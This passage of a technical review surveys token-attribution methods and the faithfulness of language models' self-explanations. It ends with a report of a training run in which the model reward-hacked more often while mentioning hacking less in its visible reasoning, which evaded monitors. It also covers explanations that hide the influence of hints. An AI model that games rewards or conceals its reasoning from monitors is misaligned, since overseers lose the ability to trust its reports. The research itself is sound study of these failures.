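Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that even Integrated Gradients can miss tokens that matter. Their example is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) with baseline (−1, −1) and input (0, 0). The function is zero along the whole path, so x₁ and x₂ both score zero, yet raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. However, completeness requires the scores to sum to zero here because the output is the same at the baseline and the input. The scores don't measure the effect of a larger change.

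HETA scores each token's contribution to the next token the model produces. It multiplies M, the token's influence across layers, by an equally weighted sum of two other quantities, S and I:

score = M × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × I)

- M follows attention through the layers from the token to the position where the model makes its prediction, taking into account the size of what each layer passes on. The values of M add up to 1 over the prompt.
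- S is second-order sensitivity, or how fast the gradients themselves change when the token's embedding changes. The full table of these second derivatives, called the Hessian, is too large to compute, so the researchers estimate the part they need with random vectors.
- I is the information lost when the token is masked. It measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they don't change.

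Second derivatives can reveal an effect where gradients are zero. In the hospital note, the second derivative with respect to a and b together is −0.8. But HETA's published algorithm uses only second derivatives within a single token's embedding, so it would miss this kind of repetition between tokens. The second derivatives are also zero in the researchers' own example. The case for HETA therefore depends on its results.

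Pramanik and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-J 6B, Phi-3-Medium 14B and Llama-3.1 70B. They used three datasets from earlier work. LongRA places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", TellMeWhy contains questions about characters' motives, and WikiBio contains biographies for the model to continue. One measure, Soft-NC, perturbs the input according to the scores and records how much the output probabilities shift. On this measure, HETA scored two to seven times as high as the best of nine earlier methods. Its lead nearly disappeared on standard deletion and insertion tests, as the results for GPT-J on LongRA show. Higher is better in every row.

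| Test | HETA | Best earlier method | Integrated Gradients | ContextCite | Attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC | 10.3 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 1.42 | 0.41 |
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Insertion | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The best earlier method in the last two rows is GiLOT, which the researchers left out of the Soft-NC comparison. On deletion, GiLOT and HETA differ by less than the variation between runs that the researchers allow for (up to 0.04). They don't explain why HETA has a fivefold lead on one test and almost none on another.

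Their fourth dataset has 2,000 passages, each joining an irrelevant story to a science text that answers a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words that matter. The score is the share of attribution on those words minus the share on the story. Since the shares sum to 1, no method can score above 1, but the reported figures for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10. Either the definition or the figures are wrong, so the figures are not usable evidence.

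An intervention test is more persuasive. The researchers replaced the internal signals from high-scoring tokens with signals from a reference run and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. On GPT-J, HETA's token ranking correlated with these drops at 0.78, compared with 0.49 for attention alone and 0.41 for plain gradients.

### The dispute over attention weights

Each layer of a current language model contains several *attention heads*. At every position, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens so far, and mixes information from them in those proportions. A large weight does not necessarily mean that the token was important.

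*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. It used BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, with one attention layer on top. If the weights explained the output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. Neither held reliably. The rank correlation between attention and the effects of deleting words was about 0.4 for classifying discharge summaries by whether the patient had diabetes, and about 0.1 for telling baseball posts from hockey posts. Deletion effects and gradients agreed more with each other than either did with attention.

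They then changed the attention weights by hand without changing the rest of the network. In one negative film review, the model had put most of its attention weight on "waste". When they concentrated the weights on other words, including "was", the output was still 0.01. A reader shown the second set of weights would have explained the same prediction quite differently.

The results were better for simple networks that process each word separately before the attention layer, where correlations with gradients were between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that the failure comes from mixing information between words. In a BiLSTM, the numbers stored at "was" already contain information about the surrounding words, so a model attending to "was" may still be using "waste". Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also mix information between words in each layer.

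Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model, because weights inserted by hand into a trained network are not weights the network would have learned. They proposed four tests, including training a model from the start to produce misleading weights and comparing attention with uniform weights. Misleading weights existed, but they performed poorly in a diagnostic test that used frozen weights from trained models. The learned weights therefore contained useful information, even if other weights could produce the same output.

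The two findings are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that more than one attention map can be consistent with the same prediction, which matters to someone who wants to know which words were responsible for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this doesn't make a model's attention map arbitrary. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to get faithful scores for input words, since other methods were designed for that purpose.

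### Attention as a cheap predictor of deletion effects

Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, and measuring how deletions change the output can show which weights to trust. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini outputs the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three field-goal distances in the text, but two others attended to apparently unrelated words, so averaging over all heads obscures the useful head's weights.

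AT2 learns a coefficient for each attention head. The researchers made 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 training examples and chose the coefficients so that the weighted attention best predicted the effects. For a new text, AT2 only has to combine the attention weights using the same coefficients. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, it beat both plain gradients and averaged attention, and did about as well as methods that make many new deletions for every text. However, AT2 adds up separate scores, as ContextCite does, so repeated information causes the same problem.

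*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, each region has more than a thousand attention values. Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), combines attention with gradients. It weights what each token passes through attention by the gradient of the chosen output. None of these methods uses a raw attention map as an explanation.

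### Access and cost

| Method | What it requires | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | model weights | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | model weights | usually 20 to 300 of each |
| AT2 | internal attention data, and about 64,000 forward passes once per model | less than half the time of a forward pass |
| ContextCite | output probabilities | 32 or more forward passes |
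| Leave-one-out | output probabilities or text | one run per part |

In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' timings on Llama-3.1-8B, a backward pass took roughly four times as long as a forward pass (an ordinary run of the model), so 20 steps of Integrated Gradients take about as long as 100 forward passes. For a note with 20 sentences, deleting each one in turn is faster. For separate scores on 1,000 tokens, Integrated Gradients with 20 steps takes about a tenth as long as leave-one-out, but with 300 steps it takes longer. Gradients also need extra memory. HETA needs the model's weights and also masks every token, so it doesn't avoid the repeated runs that deletion requires.

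Some commercial models don't give outsiders access to their weights or probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these models. It trains a stand-in on the model's prompts and responses to judge which sentences belong together, then uses the stand-in to train a small network that scores a new prompt in one pass. The scores are faithful only to the extent that the stand-in matches the original model. Gradients computed on an open model in place of a closed one have the same limitation, because even similar models can respond differently, as van Aken and colleagues' models did to age.

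## What a score refers to in generated text, and how to test it

A language model's own tokens become part of its input, so anyone who computes an attribution has to decide whether those tokens can receive credit. Nguyen illustrates the problem with a prompt that asks for a French translation of "The dog is black." The model writes "Le chien est noir." Both the words "Le chien est" and the word "black" in the prompt helped to make "noir" likely. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, gives most of the credit to "Le chien est" if the model's own words can receive it. If they can't, most of the credit goes to "black", which is also correct but answers a different question.

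### Five choices behind every score

Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes an attribution should state five choices, which together make up an *Attribution Contract*:

- **The explained score.** For "noir" this could be its probability, its log-probability or its logit, which is the raw number the model computes for a token before turning the numbers for all tokens into probabilities.
- **What stays fixed.** The model still reads these parts at their actual values, but they receive no credit.
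- **The target output.** This could be "noir" alone or the whole French sentence.
- **The generation process.** Most language models write from left to right. Some diffusion language models start with a masked text and fill it in over many steps, so one can also ask which step settled on a particular word.
- **The features that can receive credit.** These could be the prompt's tokens alone, or the model's earlier tokens as well.

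The translation allows at least three questions:

| Question | Target | Stays fixed | Can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the words so far made "noir" likely? | "noir" | nothing | prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Given "Le chien est", which prompt words made "noir" likely? | "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt |
| Which prompt words shaped the translation? | whole sentence | whole sentence | prompt |

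To see how much these choices matter, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive attribution, the model's own tokens received 29% of it, the question 25%, and the general instructions at the start 10%. The other 36% went to formatting markers, especially the one that opens the text, which tends to receive attribution although it has no content. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the shares could be quite different for long outputs.

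Nguyen then held the model's own tokens fixed. This removed their 29% share and also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

Changing the explained score had a similar effect. For the same token, the rankings correlated at 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. The log-probability rises whenever the probability does, but their rankings differ because Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path along which the probability changes. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so plain gradients would rank the tokens identically. Over the path, explaining the probability gives more weight to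 the points where the model gives the token a higher probability.

The part held fixed can also be inside the model. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses the sub-networks for each token, and its choices can switch abruptly as Integrated Gradients moves from the empty input to the real one. The output then jumps, but gradients capture only gradual change. For example, if a function is 0 up to the halfway point and 1 afterwards, its gradient is zero on both sides, so its input would score zero even though the output changed by 1. This breaks completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in the output. On 60 of the questions, the sum had a median error of 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's choices to the ones it made for the real input, the error fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. However,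 this version leaves out any effect a word has by changing which sub-networks the model uses.

### Blaming a hallucination on the wrong words

Confusing these questions can lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. Suppose a model summarises a hospital note and writes that the patient "went home on warfarin", a blood thinner that the note never mentions. The developer computes an attribution for "warfarin" that can give credit to every earlier token. Most of the credit goes to "went home on" and very little to the note. The developer concludes that the note had nothing to do with the error and that the model's own wording caused it.

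Nguyen calls this the *self-attribution fallacy*. The scores correctly identify the words that helped the model predict the next token, but the developer wanted to know which part of the note led to the false statement. To find that out, the developer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the note. The highest score might then go to a mention of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which doctors often prescribe blood thinners. The developer could check this by deleting the mention and recomputing the probability of "warfarin" after the same words. Based on the original scores, the developer might change how the model generates text, but the note-only scores give a reason to look instead at how it handles one passage of the note.

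If the earlier words are held fixed, the scores leave out any influence the note had through those words. For example, the model may have mentioned the irregular heartbeat earlier in its summary because of the note, and then written "warfarin" because of that mention.

### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced CAGE to include such indirect influence. It can use almost any of the methods described so far as its starting point, and usually works with whole sentences:

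1. For each sentence the model generated, score everything before it, including the model's own earlier sentences.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. For each route from a prompt sentence to the answer, multiply the shares along the way, and add up the routes.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P and Q, and the model writes one intermediate step before its answer. The step gets 0.8 of its credit from P and 0.2 from Q. The answer gets 0.1 from P, 0.3 from Q and 0.6 from the step. Judged by direct influence alone, Q matters three times as much as P. With the route through the step included, P gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and Q gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so the order reverses. For longer outputs, put the shares in a matrix A, with a row for each sentence that receives influence and a column for each that exerts it. The sum over all routes is then

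A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One task used maths word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They assumed that every original sentence mattered about equally, and counted how many received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE beat direct scores in 17 of 20 combinations of model and starting method. For Llama 3 8B, CAGE raised the proportion of sentences in that range from 0.26 to 0.44 when the starting method removed sentences, but with Integrated Gradients the proportion went from 0.16 to 0.15. Following routes evidently can't make up for poor starting scores. The measure may favour CAGE a little, since adding up several routes tends to even out the credit. But CAGE also did better in every test that removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability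 of the original output fell.

CAGE makes fairly strong assumptions. A sentence that made the answer less likely gets no direct credit, however much it mattered. Because of the rescaling, CAGE also passes all of a step's credit back to the prompt, even if the model wrote that step mostly from what it had learned in training. Walker and Ewetz report that results got substantially worse when they dropped either rule.

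### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers usually compare attributions by checking whether the high-scoring parts affect the output. A *deletion test* removes parts of the input from the highest score to the lowest and records the explained score after each removal. An *insertion test* starts with everything removed and restores the parts in the same order. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies both tests to a model that reads images and text. To save computation, it sorts the tokens into at most 20 groups and removes or restores one group at a time, so each test takes at most 21 runs.

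In the earlier hospital note, either sentence A or sentence B is enough to raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.1 to 0.9, and sentence C is irrelevant.

| Ranking | Deletion | Average | Insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C, A, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 |

A good ranking makes the probability fall early in the deletion test and rise early in the insertion test, so the average probability should be low for deletion and high for insertion. Some papers, including those on MExGen and HETA, instead report the size of the change on deletion, so higher is better. For generated text, Nguyen adds that the test should remove only the features that could receive credit and should rescore the original output. Letting the model write a new output would test a different claim.

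Completeness depends on the sum of the scores, but these tests use only their order. If A and B each score 4 instead of 0.4, the total is ten times too large, but the order and the test results stay the same. Conversely, an attribution that gives all 0.8 to the sentence about the sister is complete but does badly on both tests. In Nguyen's experiments with the mixture-of-experts model, the rankings still beat random ones for 91% of output tokens on deletion and 78% on insertion, despite the large completeness errors. The size of the error correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22).

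### Better than random words?

Removing most of a text damages almost any prediction, so a large drop is weak evidence unless random deletions do less damage. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build this comparison into a test that keeps the top 20% of tokens and removes the rest. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty review 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72. The two words therefore retain

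(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79%

of the effect. The test repeats this with 50 random sets of words of the same size. If the chosen words beat 46 of them, their win rate is 92%, where about 50% would be no better than chance.

The result depends on whether the test deletes or replaces the other words. In the same example, replacing them with words from other reviews lowers the win rate to 68%. Basu and Chakraborty compared the two procedures for seven language models on four English tasks. The largest gap was for attention scores from a Llama 3.2 model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement, so the choice of procedure would determine whether these scores pass the test. For long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves such an odd text.

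With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these worse than random, but about half were within five points of 50%, and I would read those as no better than random. Most of the 18 used gradients as the scoring method, which sometimes gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence and ignored the adjectives. For three models, Basu and Chakraborty also compared the high-scoring words with words that people had marked as important. The overlap had no detectable correlation with the win rate, so agreement with human judgement was not a useful substitute for the test.

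Soft-NC, one of the tests used to evaluate HETA, removes each token at random with a probability that depends on its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that one method can therefore beat another by giving higher scores overall, even if both rank the tokens identically. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's 0.2, the test removes about 80 of 100 tokens for the first and 20 for the second. The paper proposes raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that the averages match. This flaw may partly explain why HETA's lead was so much larger on Soft-NC than on ordinary deletion, but confirming that would require rerunning the comparison with equal amounts removed.

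### The impossibility theorem

People often want to use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods can't guarantee anything about this. The theorem has three main premises:

- The method is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
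- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about. An all-zero embedding usually does.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Suppose a rule uses only the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. According to the theorem, the rule's worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and its worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1. A coin flip reaches this limit, since it has a 0.5 chance of recognising each.

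An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Suppose one model is f(x) = 0.5x, and another is f(x) = x up to 0.75 and f(x) = 1.5 − x after that. Both outputs go from 0 to 0.5, so both models give the feature a score of 0.5. But near the input, increasing x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the argument to more features, because adding functions of other features doesn't change this score.

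The proof is for features that vary continuously, such as the numbers in an embedding, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few separate values. Sentences that are either present or absent cause a similar problem. In the hospital note, you couldn't tell from the Shapley values whether deleting A would change the answer.

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether trained networks behave like its counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The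 experiments did not include text, so how often these methods fail in the same way on language models is still an open question.

The theorem doesn't cover several cases. If the model is a weighted sum, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The most general solution is to change the feature and run the model again. Broad questions can require many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten features. But finding out what happens when one particular sentence is missing takes only two runs, which is why leave-one-out is reliable for that question. Nguyen points out that the theorem also doesn't apply to Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, because the method isn't complete there, though this doesn't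 prove that the scores work.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a related conclusion for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the slope at one point puts no limit on outputs elsewhere. It becomes informative once the user knows that the slopes are small and can't change quickly. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. An attribution is therefore more useful if it comes with evidence that the model responds smoothly, but the people who most want explanations usually have models too complicated to guarantee smoothness.

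### When methods disagree

People often run several explanation methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen the methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods to an older kind of network that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared each method's 11 highest-scoring words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were in the same position in both lists. Requiring the same position is a strict test, and some pairs agreed more on which words made the list. Plain gradients and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words.

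In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Some disagreement between methods is harmless. Leave-one-out and Shapley values, for example, score sentence A differently because they measure different things. But methods can also be biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that some methods favour certain kinds of words or positions, and that these preferences vary with the model and the random seed. A high score for "the" could therefore mean that the model relies on the word or that the method tends to pick such words. Agreement between methods is also limited evidence, because two methods with the same bias will agree.

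Even a perfect method would give unstable rankings if important features usually occur together. "Stage IV" and "metastases" often appear in the same hospital notes, so two models could predict equally well while one relies more on the first phrase and the other on the second. A faithful ranking must therefore differ between the two models. If a hospital retrains its model, the main reason for its predictions might change even though its patients have not. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this conflict between faithfulness and stability.

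### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the learning is removed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed two tests of this and applied them to methods that highlight the important parts of an image. One test replaces the trained network with an untrained one with random weights. The other trains the same kind of network on shuffled labels, so there is no real connection between image and label to learn. Some widely used methods produced much the same highlights regardless. Their results also looked like those of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using any model. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks.

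The choice of images may account for part of this, since a picture of a single digit contains little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The highlights for trained networks then fell on the right object and looked clearly different from those for random networks. Plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation both passed. Failing the original check is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Passing shows that the highlights depend on what the model learned, but they may still describe it incorrectly.

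The same problem occurs with text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar test on BERT with all its weights randomised. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, its internal numbers still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on them predicted this better than chance. Some of the correlations arose because so many numbers were tested at once, and a standard statistical correction would remove them. But a random network also turns different words into different numbers, so a classifier can learn from those numbers which words go with positive reviews. The paper's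 remedy is to run the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and count only what the trained network adds. For classifiers of this kind, the comparison eliminated some false findings and substantially reduced the effects that remained.

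## Asking the model to explain itself

The easiest way to explain an output is to ask the model for an explanation. After a model has called a patient high-risk, anyone can ask it why and get a fluent paragraph, without using gradients, deleting parts of the input or accessing the weights. However, the model produces this *self-explanation* as it produces any other text, one probable token at a time, so the paragraph is not guaranteed to match what led to the answer.

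Self-explanations come in three main forms:

- A *rationale* follows the answer: "High risk, because the cancer has spread to the liver."
- *Chain-of-thought* reasoning precedes it. The model writes out its steps and then answers.
- A *counterfactual self-explanation* states a change that would have led to a different answer: "I would have said low risk if the scan had shown no metastases."

Reasoning written before an answer can help cause it, because the model reads its own earlier tokens, but a rationale written after the answer can't. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between two kinds of faithfulness. The first is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The second is whether the explanation correctly describes what the answer depended on, which a rationale can do as well as a chain of thought can. Most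 of the research below is about the second kind.

### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues put hints towards wrong answers in their prompts. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the explanations gave other reasons.

In the standard test, researchers record a model's answer, insert a word into the prompt, and run the model again in a fresh conversation. They then check whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

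Siegel and colleagues give two examples in which Qwen2.5-72B judged whether one sentence follows from another. In one, a teacher in a museum warns her students about their behaviour, and the second sentence says she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model was certain that the text neither supported nor contradicted this ("neutral"). When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", it switched to "contradiction" with 97% probability, and its explanation cited the word. In the other example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the question is whether he is outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" moved the model from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "yes, this follows", but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

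If we check only whether an explanation mentions the words that changed an answer, an explanation that repeats the whole prompt will always pass. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) points out that a useful explanation must also leave out what had no effect. There are therefore four cases to count, depending on whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. The table gives invented counts for two models, each with 100 inserted words, of which 20 changed the answer.

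| | Changed, mentioned (a) | Changed, not mentioned (b) | No change, mentioned (c) | No change, not mentioned (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective model | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Wordy model | 12 | 8 | 48 | 32 |

Both models mention 60% of the words that mattered. But the wordy model also mentions 60% of the words that didn't, so its explanations give no clue as to which are which. Siegel and colleagues' measure, *Phi-CCT*, is the correlation between the two yes/no facts, change and mention:

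Phi-CCT = (a × d − b × c) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

A perfect explainer would score 1 on this measure. The selective model scores (864 − 64) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 800 / 1,600 = 0.5. The wordy model scores zero because its numerator is 384 − 384.

The score also depends on how often insertions change the answer. Suppose only 2% do, and the selective model still mentions 60% of those words and 10% of the others. Its Phi-CCT falls to 0.22, although its explanations are as selective as before. In practice, random insertions rarely change answers, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare. Siegel and colleagues propose a second measure that avoids this problem. It uses the two mention rates, 60% and 10% here, and combines results from prompts that request shorter or longer explanations. They tested 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and larger and more capable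 models generally did better on both measures.

However, a mention is weak evidence that an explanation is honest. The explanation "The greyish building is irrelevant" would count as mentioning "greyish" even if that word had reversed the model's answer.

### Training for faithful explanations

Developers can train models to score higher on a measure of faithfulness. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted either random words, such as "secretly", or hints towards a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into prompts. The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so always mentioning them would have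 earned no more than never mentioning them.

The table gives Phi-CCT before and after training, for unseen questions from the two training datasets and for two datasets the models had not trained on.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before | After | New datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
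| Llama, hints | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Training clearly worked on familiar datasets. The models' improvement on random words hardly carried over to new datasets, whereas Qwen's improvement on hints carried over completely. Hints follow a few fixed templates, which probably makes them easier to recognise. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The largest such gain on familiar datasets was Llama's, from 0.05 to 0.18 in the results table, but the paper's text and the table are inconsistent about which kind Llama was trained on.

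Some of the improvement may not be real. Before training, Cheah and colleagues made a single record of which insertions changed the answer, and they rewarded the model according to that record throughout. They warn that the trained model's answers may have drifted towards the old record, which would raise the score without improving the explanations.

In one of their examples, Llama had to choose what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, would do next. When the word "tutorially" was inserted into one of the options, Llama switched to the answer that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. After training, it explained that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contained the word, even though it contradicted the answer and didn't say that the word had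 affected it.

The researchers also trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. After this training, Qwen's responses for random words correlated with the truth at 0.55, up from 0.24. But its explanations still tended to leave out the influential words, so a model can apparently learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained language models to give explanations that agree with attributions. They computed one attribution for the model's answer and another for the text of its explanation, then measured how similarly the two ranked the words of the prompt. Their dataset contains more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations, from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled five explanations for each answer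 and trained the model to prefer the one whose attribution had the highest rank correlation with the answer's attribution over the one with the lowest.

On one set of common-sense questions, with LIME as the attribution method, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average correlation from 0.182 to 0.206 and the average for the worst of the five explanations from 0.050 to 0.079. Accuracy barely changed. These gains are small, and for Qwen2.5-7B the worst-explanation score rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

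The gains also largely disappeared when the researchers measured them with a different attribution method. LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients picked the same best explanation for only about 20% of questions, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random orderings of five explanations would agree just as often, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. The approach is also limited because it compares the words that influenced the answer with the words that influenced the explanation, ignoring the explanation's meaning. An explanation such as "I ignored the patient's age" depends heavily on the word "age", so it could score well even though it denies that age influenced the answer.

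### Counterfactual self-explanations

A claim such as "I would have answered differently if the scan had been clear" is easier to check, because a researcher can edit the note and run the model again. Researchers write counterfactual texts like this edited note to measure how a model responds to a concept, but here the model has to write its own.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, tried to change its own answer with as small an edit as possible, and then classified the edited version. In one task the texts were film reviews, and in the other the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers counted the edit as a faithful explanation if the model's answer changed.

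Model size made the biggest difference. It correlated with the success rate at 0.87, and the rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made a larger share of their edits to words that people marked as important. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), whose procedure the study adapted, had found that faithfulness varied a lot between models and tasks.

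Prompting a model for better explanations sometimes made them less faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the model name the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and matched human judgement better but changed the model's answer less often. Someone judging the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

The success rate may overstate how well models can predict their own answers. Changing "dull" to "gripping" throughout a review would reverse the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a larger model could do better just because it is better at interpreting reviews. Researchers could separate these two abilities by having a different model write the edits and checking whether they work equally well.

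Checking a counterfactual claim also takes more than one run if the model picks its words at random. Suppose it answers "high risk" 60% of the time, both before and after an edit. Two single runs would then give different answers 48% of the time, although the edit had no effect. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that what a model "would have answered" is the range of answers it gives to the edited prompt, with their probabilities. Anyone who can query the model can estimate these probabilities by running the edited prompt repeatedly. Some other researchers favour counterfactual answers that stay close to the original. This is useful for comparing models, but Beckers points out that it makes the edits that matter for an explanation harder to find.

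### When the reward process sees the reasoning

Training can also make explanations less faithful. In October 2026, Google reported on a training run in which the process that assigned rewards could see the model's written reasoning. Some of the model's solutions were *reward hacks*, which get a high score without doing the task as intended, such as code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

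Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. Over the same run, signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for these terms would have wrongly thought that hacking was declining. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned rewards, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that exposing the reasoning to that process caused the model to mention hacking less, although the run was small and not part of any production model.

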